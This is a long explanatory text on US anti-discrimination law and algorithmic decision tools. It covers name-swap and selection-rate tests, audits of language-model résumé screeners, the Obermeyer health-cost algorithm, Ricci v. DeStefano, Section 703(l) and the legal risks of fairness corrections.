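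Error-rate tests compare people who deserved the same result. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two versions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *Equalised odds* requires selection rates to be equal across groups among people with *y* = 1, and also among people with *y* = 0. *Equal opportunity* requires this only among people with *y* = 1. The lender that scores by district fails both tests because it refuses a far larger share of the Black applicants who would repay than of the white applicants who would repay.

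These comparisons matter mostly after the prima facie case, when a company defends its model as accurate. They also require reliable data on the true outcome, *y*, which is hard to get because of biased performance ratings and selective labels (outcomes are observed only for the people who were selected).

### A screener that passes every swap

The two kinds of test can give very different results in the screener example. Suppose neither the three-year employment rule nor the scoring stage uses race or anything that signals it. Then *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *b*) for every possible file, so swapping race on all 1,400 applications changes no decisions.

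An analyst who looks only at applicants who meet the employment rule will also find no disparity, because the scoring stage selects exactly 50% of each group. Across all applicants, however, the impact ratio is 0.70.

A group's selection rate depends on both the rule and the people it meets:

selection rate of group *a* = Σ *f*(*x*, *a*) × (share of group *a* with file *x*)

The sum runs over every kind of file. A swap test measures only *f*, not the shares. Here the rule is the same for both groups, but 60% of white applicants and only 42% of Black applicants have the employment record it requires. Half of those shares are 30% and 21%, respectively.

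So passing a swap test does not rebut a disparate impact claim. It is decent evidence against one form of disparate treatment, but the result would be the same if the employer had adopted the three-year rule to exclude Black applicants.

### Equal rates and unequal treatment

The opposite result is possible too. Suppose the employer replaces the screener with a language model that reads each résumé with the name attached. It selects 27% of each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. The employer then swaps the names:

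| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected under their own names | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 108 of 400 (27%) |
| Selected, but rejected after the swap | 40 | 16 |
| Rejected, but selected after the swap | 40 | 16 |

The swap changes 112 decisions, or 8% of the total. Fifty-six people, 40 of them white and 16 Black, missed a place they would have won under a name suggesting the other race. In the formula, *f* now depends on *a*, but the differences cancel in the sum.

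Comparing selection rates misses flipped decisions that cancel out, and so does a careless reading of the swap test. The white-sounding name wins in 56 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 56, so the net gap is zero and McNemar's test detects no significant difference. Only the share of flipped decisions reveals a possible problem. Title VII protects individuals, as the Court stressed in *Manhart*, so a benefit to one Black applicant does not make up for rejecting another.

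New York City's bias audits report impact ratios, so they would flag the three-year rule and give the language model in this example a perfect result. Gaebler and colleagues note that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months after the law took effect.

Real models behave somewhat like this one. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. Only the white-named applicant passed in 871 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant passed in 904. The net gap was 0.14 percentage points, but the two applicants received different decisions in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total.

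Those flips might have a pattern, for example if a model selects white-sounding names more often for sales jobs and Black-sounding names more often for community work. Comparing selection rates within each job would expose that pattern. The flips might instead be noise. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and did not repeat runs under the same name, so their counts cannot show whether the flips came from race, chance or a reaction to one name.

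Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of fictitious résumés under names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. They repeated their runs because they found that language models do not always give the same output for the same input. Two models then rated the applicants out of ten. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the last sentence of each summary, which evaluated the applicant's fit, its average ratings did not differ significantly between groups. But with a pass mark of six, changing the name changed the decision in 8.8% of pairs. When Gemma, a Google model, was the judge, the figure was 10.2%.

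Much of this instability probably had little to do with race. Nghiem and colleagues looked at cases where changing the name produced an unusually large shift in the tone of that last sentence. In 72% to 88% of them, running the same name twice also produced a large shift. An applicant who loses a job because of this instability has good reason to complain about an arbitrary process, but would struggle to prove that race was the cause. If 8% of decisions change when the name changes and 7% change when the same name is run again, the evidence of reliance on race is weak.

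### What audits of hiring models have found

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the largest experiment, which began with GPT-3.5, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, randomly drew the work histories, education and skills, and gave each résumé a random name that signalled race and gender. They did not need matched pairs, because with random names and so large a sample, only the names can explain a systematic difference.

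On a scale of 0 to 100, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. With a pass mark of 80, about 35% of résumés passed. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

A test by race alone would barely detect the penalty for Black men. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower scores. The four-fifths rule would also miss the penalty. If the four groups were equal in size, about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would pass, an impact ratio of about 0.91, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

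The version published in 2025 added four models. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women, but is inconsistent about whether all five or only most gave Black men lower scores. The study is closer to a swap test than to disparate impact analysis, which Kim and Eisler cite it as an example of, because randomisation removed the differences in work history and education that produce most disparate impact claims.

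Audits of the same model can produce conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised Black men. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority candidates higher than men and white candidates. The three teams gave the model different materials and instructions. One asked for a yes or no, another for a score out of 100, and the third for a rating from 1 to 5. They may also have used different releases of the model. A finding of bias therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt, cut-off and set of files.

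In most recent audits of chat models, the results lean towards Black and female candidates. Every model from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Ten of twelve models favoured women. The largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Because that model passed only about a quarter of applicants, the gap put men's pass rate at about 0.79 times women's, just under the four-fifths threshold. No other gap in the audit was large enough to cross it.

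Karvonen and Marks found that realistic context can create racial and gender gaps in interview rates that a simple test doesn't show. They gave models instructions against bias and added details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer that tests only a bare prompt may therefore miss gaps that appear with the longer prompt it deploys.

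Other results conflict with these. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a test of three language models on real résumés. HR Dive reports that across 550 résumés, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Those models matched texts by similarity instead of answering questions, which may explain part of the difference. *FAIRE* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates' résumés, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B marked them down more than any other group's.

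The direction of the tilt does not matter for a disparate treatment claim, since Title VII also protects white men. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesize that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training may have produced the tilt towards women and minorities.

Their study comes closest to measuring a real applicant pool. Of the 801 teaching applicants, 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic, and 67% were women. When GPT-3.5 rated the actual applications, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants. When the researchers also counted the second-highest rating as a pass, white applicants passed more often. When the third-highest rating also counted, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but they show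 that the choice of cut-off can reverse an apparent disparity. Hiding names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios.

But the school district did not use software to rate applicants, as far as the researchers knew. None of these audits measured how a deployed screener affected the people who applied. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* are trying to obtain such data.

### The health-cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, provides the best-known evidence that a harmful racial disparity can arise without any use of race. The study used records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large American hospital to examine software that picked out patients for extra care. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

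The software predicted each patient's medical costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. But Black patients with the same illnesses as white patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients at the automatic cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Selecting patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

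This software would have passed most of the standard tests. Race was not an input, so removing or swapping it would not have changed the scores. The predictions were also about equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Comparing selection rates would not have shown Black patients at a disadvantage either, since they made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected. The researchers found the disparity because they had measures of health and could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

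The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. In October 2019, New York regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent, UnitedHealth, and asked it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. In 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives for information about similar tools.

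A federal health rule adopted in 2024 required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex and other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule's general ban on discrimination also covered tools like the health-cost software, which did not use race as an input. But the duty to identify risky tools depended on their inputs, so a hospital checking for tools that use race would not have flagged this software.

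### Can race change while all else stays the same?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the logic of swap tests in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social category, made up of the history, relationships and meanings that come with it, so there is no raceless applicant to whom a researcher could add one race or another. In her view, researchers who look for "the effect of race" mistakenly treat race like a drug that they could give to one of two otherwise identical people.

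The employment rule treats a Black applicant and a white applicant alike if both have three unbroken years of work, but if employers discriminate, the Black applicant may have overcome more to build that record. The two may therefore differ in more than race, even though their files match. Calling them "otherwise identical" assumes a view about which differences count as part of race and which count as merit.

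Courts also have to choose what to hold fixed when they ask whether sex made a difference. In *Bostock*, which concerned the firing of gay and transgender workers, the majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and concluded that sex made the difference. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, compared the same man with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

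The usual reply is that a swap test needs to change only a signal of race, not race itself. An employer reading a résumé responds to the name on the page, and a researcher can change that name. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin made a version of this argument in 2011, when they proposed studying the effect of perceived race. Naftali Weinberger defended experiments on signals against Kohler-Hausmann's objection in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022).

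The reply is especially strong for software. A résumé is text, so anyone with access to the system can replace "Greg" with "Jamal", changing nothing else, and measure the effect. If the rating falls, the system relied on the name. Calling the result racial discrimination takes a further judgment, open to argument, about what the name means to people and in the text the model learned from.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection is a more serious problem for causal fairness. That test needs an account of the whole life an applicant would have had as a member of another race, which she says cannot be specified. A claimant would be wise to base a disparate treatment case on a test that swaps applicants' names, and to use selection rates to show the effects of segregated schools and unequal work histories.

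### A test plan for both theories

A company that wants to know where it stands under both theories has to test the system it actually uses, with the same prompts, settings and cut-offs, and keep a copy of the version it tested. A plan for the hypothetical employer would include these steps:

1. Swap names on real applications, using many names for each group, a nameless version and both orders if the system compares candidates. Report the flips in each direction as well as the net gap.
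2. Run the same file several times under one name, and under different names from the same group, to measure how many decisions change without any change of race.
3. Remove or alter suspected proxies, such as colleges and postcodes, and record which decisions change.
4. Compare selection rates at every stage and for every job, using the people who actually applied. Break the figures down by race and gender together, and report the numbers of people as well as the ratios.
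5. Check the target against some other measure of what the company cares about, as Obermeyer and colleagues checked costs against health.

The size of the test limits what it can detect. Suppose that 8% of decisions flip when the name changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net gap of one percentage point, the employer needs about 6,300 pairs. With one swap for each of its 1,400 applicants, it can reliably detect only gaps of about two points or more. Testing more names on each application helps, but less than adding applicants would, because versions of the same résumé tend to produce similar results.

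The employer also needs records of who chose the three-year rule, what reasons they gave, which alternatives they considered, and what they did when they saw the results. No statistical test can replace them. If the rule's impact ratio is 0.70 and no swap test finds a difference, the records may be the only evidence of whether anyone wanted the gap.

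## How to reduce a disparity without committing disparate treatment

An employer whose three-year employment rule has an impact ratio of 0.70 has a good reason to change it, because the Black applicants it rejects may sue for disparate impact. But if the employer changes its selections because of the racial figures, white applicants who lose places may sue for disparate treatment. Losing a disparate treatment suit could cost more, since Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies have also stopped pursuing most disparate impact claims, but they still pursue claims of intentional discrimination.

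### New Haven's promotion exams

The leading case on this dilemma is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and sent questionnaires to most of them. They deliberately consulted a disproportionate number of minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Two of the three examiners on every oral panel were members of minority groups. The written exam counted for 60% of the final score and the oral exam for 40%, as the firefighters' union contract required.

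| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | |
| | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | |
| | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

The city's charter required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With eight lieutenant posts open, ten candidates were eligible for immediate promotion, all of them white. For the seven captain posts, seven white candidates and two Hispanic candidates were eligible.

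City officials told the Civil Service Board, which had to certify the results, that the exams had a significant disparate impact. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. He did not yet know whether he had passed. The city threw out the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued.

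The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that it had not acted on the basis of race, because everyone took the same test and nobody got a promotion. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that, however well-meaning its aim, "the City made its employment decision because of race". The city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification.

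### A strong basis in evidence

The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify disparate treatment, or could do so only if the employer was actually violating the law. Kennedy rejected the first position because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination, and the second because employers would hardly ever correct a problem voluntarily if they first had to be certain that it was illegal. The city and the federal government argued that a good-faith belief that the law required the change should be enough. Kennedy thought this would encourage employers to discard sound tests at the slightest hint of a disparity, which would produce quotas in practice.

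He chose a standard from constitutional cases about government programmes to remedy past discrimination. Before an employer takes race-based action to avoid a disparate impact, it must have a *strong basis in evidence* to believe that it would be liable for that impact if it did not act.

The pass rates alone did not meet this standard. All the impact ratios were far below 0.8, and nobody disputed the prima facie case, but the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The consulting firm had offered to document the exams' validity, but the city never accepted.

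Kennedy also found too little evidence of an alternative:

- **A different weighting.** Counting the written exam for 30% and the oral for 70% would have put two Black candidates in line for lieutenant and one for captain. But the city had no evidence that this was an equally valid way to choose officers.
- **Banding.** The city had once rounded scores to whole numbers and treated everyone with the same number as tied. Doing so again would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Kennedy held that adopting it after seeing the results, in order to raise minority candidates' standing, would itself have been illegal.
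- **Assessment centres.** A competitor of the consulting firm suggested that watching candidates perform typical tasks would have produced a smaller disparity. He had not studied the exams in detail, and other testimony indicated that the city could not have used this method in 2003.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that an employer does not discriminate by race when it drops a test it has good cause to think it could not justify. Her standard would have given employers more freedom to drop tests but, like the majority's, it required some evidence about the test as well as the scores.

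Kennedy added that if the city now used the results and Black firefighters sued, it could defend itself by arguing that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. Despite that assurance, a federal appeals court in 2011 let Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had not been part of *Ricci*, sue the city over the 60/40 weighting.

### Why the timing mattered

Kennedy wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race, and he approved of the care that New Haven's consultants had taken to involve minority firefighters. But once an employer has announced its criteria and candidates have competed under them, the candidates can legitimately expect it not to discard the results because of race.

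The line between design and results is harder to draw for software because a company may retrain its screener every month, so a change can come after one set of decisions and before the next. Suppose the hypothetical employer has told its 384 selected applicants that they will get interviews. If it then sees the impact ratio, withdraws the invitations and runs a different model on the same files, its conduct will closely resemble New Haven's. It is in a much better position if it honours the invitations and uses a new method for the next year's applicants, who have not yet been selected or rejected.

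Banks and colleagues note that courts could read *Ricci* narrowly because candidates had prepared for months and the city changed its mind only afterwards. Applicants can't study for a secret résumé screener, so they have a weaker claim that they relied on it. But in Kennedy's account, the city's decision was racial whether or not the firefighters had prepared, and their preparation made the injury worse. A company that reverses decisions about people it has already selected should therefore not count on the narrow reading.

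The employer with the three-year rule may have the evidence that New Haven lacked. If it has no study linking continuous employment to performance, and a work sample would choose equally good workers with an impact ratio of 0.93, the employer has a strong argument that keeping the rule would make it liable. It should gather this evidence before acting, because a court will ask what evidence the employer had when it made the decision.

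Government employers face a further uncertainty because Kennedy decided the case under Title VII and left open whether a strong basis in evidence would also satisfy the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that issue in a separate opinion.

### Section 703(l) and separate cut-offs

Some corrections are illegal no matter what evidence the employer has. One example is *within-group scoring*, which some employment agencies used before 1991 to compare test takers only with others of the same race. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test takers got the same reported score as a white applicant who did better than 70% of white test takers, even if their raw scores differed. A National Academies committee recommended that score adjustments, possibly of this kind, keep a role in a national system for referring job seekers to employers.

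Congress added Section 703(l) to Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under that section, an employer may not adjust scores, set different pass marks or "otherwise alter" the results of a hiring or promotion test because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

In the screener example, a separate score cut-off for each race would almost eliminate the gap. Of the applicants who pass the three-year rule, the employer could select the 274 white and 110 Black applicants with the highest scores. It would still fill 384 places, and the selection rates would be 27.4% for white applicants and 27.5% for Black applicants. But it would select the top 65% of the Black applicants who pass the rule and only the top 46% of the white applicants who do. Twenty-six white applicants would lose places to Black applicants with lower scores, and each could point to a cut-off that the employer had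 set by race.

Separate cut-offs would not even protect the employer from the original claim, because under *Connecticut v. Teal* the Black applicants rejected under the three-year rule could still sue.

It is unclear whether a score based on a résumé is the result of an "employment related test". The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) identified that phrase as a key term when examining whether the new ban in section 703(l) covered the state's own hiring procedures. An employer would gain little by winning the point, however, because judging people by different standards based on race is also disparate treatment under section 703(a). For the same reason, a lender that set separate cut-offs by race would face serious legal risk, even though section 703(l) covers only employment.

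### Majority-group claimants

The 26 white applicants would have to prove the same things as Black applicants in the same position. Some federal appeals courts used to require extra evidence from members of a majority group, such as signs that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, in favour of gay colleagues. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement, because Title VII protects "any individual" and does not distinguish between majority and minority groups.

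*Ames* concerned only disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argues that the decision's reasoning applies equally to disparate impact, so that white or male workers could challenge a neutral practice that excludes them disproportionately. OLC's reading fits the text better than some scholars' argument that disparate impact law protects only historically disadvantaged groups, because section 703(k) refers to a disparate impact "on the basis of race" without specifying a race.

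A company therefore has to check how a correction affects every group. Black and colleagues interviewed an engineer at a lender who described working with a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, where it can be very hard to reduce the disparities for all groups at once. A model that helps Black applicants may lower the impact ratio for Asian applicants or for women.

### Corrective methods ranked by legal risk

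*Ricci* and section 703(l) suggest asking how directly race determines a particular person's result under a proposed correction, and whether the company would have a good reason for the change if nobody had tallied the results by race. The methods below are listed from safest to riskiest under current law.

| Method | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes by group | Very low | Nobody's result changes |
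| Dropping or replacing a feature | Low, if the feature is poorly justified | The new rule is the same for everyone and has its own justification |
| Changing the target | Low, if the new target is a better measure | The company corrects an error in what the model predicts |
| Choosing among finished models by disparity | Moderate | Each model ignores race, but racial results settle which one the company uses |
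| Using the trait in training but not in use | High | Race influences the weights behind every score |
| Separate cut-offs | Prohibitive | Race directly decides who is selected |

**Measuring outcomes.** Kennedy wrote that New Haven's figures compelled officials to take a hard look at the exams, so investigating a disparity cannot itself be discrimination. But a lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. A company that finds a gap and does nothing has created evidence that a disparate impact claimant could use.

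**Dropping or replacing a feature.** The hypothetical employer can defend dropping the three-year rule by arguing that it does not identify better workers, a reason that would hold even if the rule had excluded mostly white applicants. A former regulator said in the interviews that lenders often sort possible features in advance. Features on a "red" list may not go into a model, "yellow" ones need more analysis, and "green" ones have a clear connection to credit. Removing a feature that predicts well is riskier because the racial figures may be the only reason for removing it.

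**Changing the target.** The health-cost algorithm is the best example, because a target based partly on health reduced the disparity and came closer to what hospitals wanted to know. An employer that replaces supervisors' ratings with a record of completed work can make a similar argument if the record measures job performance better.

**Choosing among finished models.** Suppose developers build 200 models without using race, and a compliance officer picks the one with the smallest racial gap among those that are equally accurate. The model doesn't use an applicant's race to calculate a score, but the officer used racial results to choose the model. Several lenders interviewed were comfortable with this method. An engineer said the legal staff accepted it because the firm used demographic data only to compare models it had already built.

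The choice becomes harder to defend if the employer gives up accuracy. Banks and colleagues think that under the reasoning of *Ricci*, a court could find discrimination when an employer adopts a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap. If the models are equally accurate, the employer can answer that it chose the equally valid, less discriminatory alternative that section 703(k) calls for. If the original model's disparity was large enough for a prima facie case, the employer can also show that it would have been liable for refusing the alternative, which New Haven could not show in *Ricci*.

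**Using the trait in training.** Developers can give the learning algorithm each past applicant's race and instruct it to reduce the racial gap as well as its errors, or they can *reweight* the training data, for example by counting each successful Black employee twice. Either way, the finished model has no input for race. Banks and colleagues list retraining on reweighted data among the responses that courts could treat as discriminatory. Such retraining may also work less well than its users expect.

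### Hiding the trait from the finished model

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use a trait to train a model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Developers had hoped that such methods would avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Hiding a trait makes no difference if the rest of an applicant's file reveals it completely. Suppose an applicant's race *a* can be calculated from the file *x* as *g*(*x*). Any rule *f*(*x*, *a*) that uses race can then be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which uses only the file and makes the same decisions. Such a model could apply a different cut-off to each race without having race as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than a rule that uses race openly.

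A person's file usually reveals the trait only in part, so the model helps or harms people according to how closely they resemble a typical member of a group. Lipton and colleagues created data on 2,000 imaginary job applicants. The men averaged 11 years' experience and the women five, and the women tended to have longer hair. Past hiring had depended only on experience. They trained a model with a well-known method for equalising hiring rates, and the model nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. As a result, some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience missed out on jobs, and some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

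Few employers would record hair length, so the team also tested the method on about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the team relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected before training. Other information in the files, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The correction turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose files looked more like those of men.

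*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the model favours students in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over students in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women therefore leaves a woman who has entered a male-dominated field worse off.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that using a separate cut-off for each group reduces a disparity with the least loss of accuracy. If the most accurate selection leaves one group's selection rate too low, the most accurate way to narrow the gap is to add the rejected members of that group who are most likely to succeed and remove the selected members of the other group who are least likely to. Repeating this until the gap closes gives each group its own cut-off, and within each group the candidates most likely to succeed are still selected first.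 A method without access to the trait has to infer who belongs to which group, so it can never close the gap with less loss of accuracy.

In the admissions data, the original model selected women at 71.4% of the rate for men. Hiding applicants' sex raised this to 77.6% at most. Using separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

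These experiments are old and tested only one corrective method, and newer methods may distribute the harm differently. The proof does not depend on the method. Its result is awkward for developers because the correction that is most accurate and easiest to explain is the one that Title VII most clearly forbids.

### Whether race-aware design is discrimination

Scholars disagree about whether the methods in the middle of the ranking discriminate at all. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang predicted that courts would treat most algorithmic fairness methods as forms of affirmative action. Developers who use these methods consider race to change how many people of each race succeed, and the Supreme Court has grown steadily less willing to accept a good motive as an excuse for doing so. Ho and Xiang therefore looked for a justification in government contracting cases,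 which allow some race-based remedies when a public body has specific evidence of its own past discrimination.

That justification would help few private employers. The rest would have to rely on older decisions such as *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed a temporary plan to correct an obvious racial imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded Black workers. The Court has never overruled *Weber*, but OLC suggests that later cases have undermined it, and a company would be taking a considerable risk by relying on it to justify a hiring system.

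In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues, contrary to Ho and Xiang, that a court should ask whether a method discriminates against anyone before asking whether it is justified as affirmative action. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and no neutral version exists before they make them. If a model underrates Black applicants because its training data is faulty, correcting it takes away only an advantage that white applicants had no right to. Kim accepts that some race-aware methods do discriminate, and would require only those to meet the strict rules for affirmative action.

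Kim's argument is strongest when developers can identify an error, such as biased supervisor ratings. It is weaker when a model predicts accurately and the groups differ in the outcome it predicts, because the developers are then changing the results without correcting an error. In the lending example, approving more southern applicants with the same 15% risk of default would need another defence.

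OLC's 2026 opinion goes further than Ho and Xiang's prediction. It maintains that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group whose share falls. On this view, if the employer adopted the work sample because it would select 104 Black applicants instead of 84, the 20 white applicants who lost places would have a claim, even though the new screener treats every file alike.

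The Supreme Court has not adopted that rule. OLC cites Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy. *Ricci* allows employers to consider how to make a test fair to every race before they use it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the majority said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that being aware of race does not make such an effort unlawful. Those passages are hard to reconcile with OLC's position, although the Court's current majority may be less sympathetic to them than the justices who wrote them.

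OLC accepts that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, because refusing without a good reason suggests that the employer wanted the disparity. But an employer that adopts the alternative because its disparity is smaller has acted to change the racial balance. Unless OLC would make an exception for alternatives that the statute requires, the employer could be accused of discrimination for either choice.

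For now, a prudent employer would have a race-neutral reason for each change and record it at the time. "The three-year rule does not predict performance" is a much safer entry in an employer's records than "we need 26 more Black hires". The reason also has to be true. Under *Arlington Heights*, a court can look at the whole history of a decision, so an email about racial targets would undermine a memo claiming that the change was made for accuracy.

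### Separating builders from testers

Black and colleagues found that many lenders try to manage this problem by separating the staff who build models (the *first line*) from the staff who check them for discrimination (the *second line*). Only the second line has data on applicants' race, which is often estimated from names and addresses. At some firms, the first line may not see the test results either.

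This arrangement gives a lender good evidence that its builders did not put race into a model or pick a feature for its racial make-up, but it does less to help them fix a disparity. One engineer said that when a model failed the test, the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong. They then sent versions back and forth until one passed. An outside vendor said that complete separation would require two full modelling teams. Another engineer, who wanted builders to deal with fairness from the start, cited failing to persuade the firm as one reason for leaving.

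Some lenders have loosened the separation. At one, the builders can run a tool that estimates a model's disparity without showing them anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions could infer a good deal about race from the changes in the results. At another, a single team builds the best model it can and only then tests it for disparities. These approaches let firms find better models earlier, but they also give the people who choose the features more knowledge of racial results.

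Fear of disparate treatment claims also limits the methods firms try. Most interviewees thought lenders would need newer methods to reduce bias in complex models, but many firms avoided any method that used demographic data in training. One engineer's firm did use such a method and found it far more effective than removing features one at a time. Black and colleagues agree with Kim that the law does not require this much caution. Their interviews took place before OLC issued its opinion, which gives cautious lawyers more reason to worry.

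Keeping racial figures from the people who revise a model cannot settle whether the revision is lawful, because a court will look at the organisation's reasons as well as what each employee knew. If the second line rejects a model because of its racial gap and the first line changes it in response, the lender has changed the model because of the gap, even if the person who rewrote it never saw the figures. New Haven's officials left the names off the lists of candidates' races and scores that they gave the Civil Service Board, but the Supreme Court still concluded that the city had acted because of race.

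## Whether liability without intent is constitutional

Critics of disparate impact law argue that the government violates the Constitution by exposing employers to one lawsuit for leaving a racial gap alone and another for closing it in the wrong way. Their argument has three steps:

1. An employer that may be liable for unequal results has to watch its results by race.
2. If it changes a decision because of those results, it discriminates by race.
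3. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not make private employers do so either.

Critics need the third step because the equal protection guarantee restrains governments, not private companies. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) supports this step with decisions such as *Anderson v. Martin* (1964), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that put each candidate's race on the ballot. The state had encouraged voters to discriminate, though it had not told anyone how to vote.

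The argument applies even if section 703(k) protects every race equally, because it concerns what employers do under pressure to avoid lawsuits. OLC thinks almost every employer faces this pressure, since nearly any job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group.

### From Scalia's warning to the 2015 safeguards

In a separate opinion in *Ricci*, the case of the New Haven firefighters, Justice Antonin Scalia questioned whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He joined the majority's ruling under Title VII but wrote that it only postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to decide that question. He wrote that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers often have to examine the racial results of their policies and act on them. He expected a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" and advised the Court to start thinking about how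 to reconcile the two.

Scalia suggested that courts might uphold disparate impact law by treating it as an "evidentiary tool" that helps to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. OLC builds its reading of Title VII on that suggestion. But Scalia doubted that the existing provisions fit it, because they give employers no defence for acting in good faith, perhaps not even when their hiring standards are also entirely reasonable. OLC responds by reading a very generous defence into the statute.

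In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but acknowledged that liability based on a statistical disparity alone could raise "serious constitutional questions". Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion listed safeguards. A claimant must show that a particular policy caused the disparity. Defendants must have a chance to explain the valid interest behind a policy, and courts should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Court orders should focus on ending the unlawful practice, because racial targets or quotas could also raise constitutional problems.

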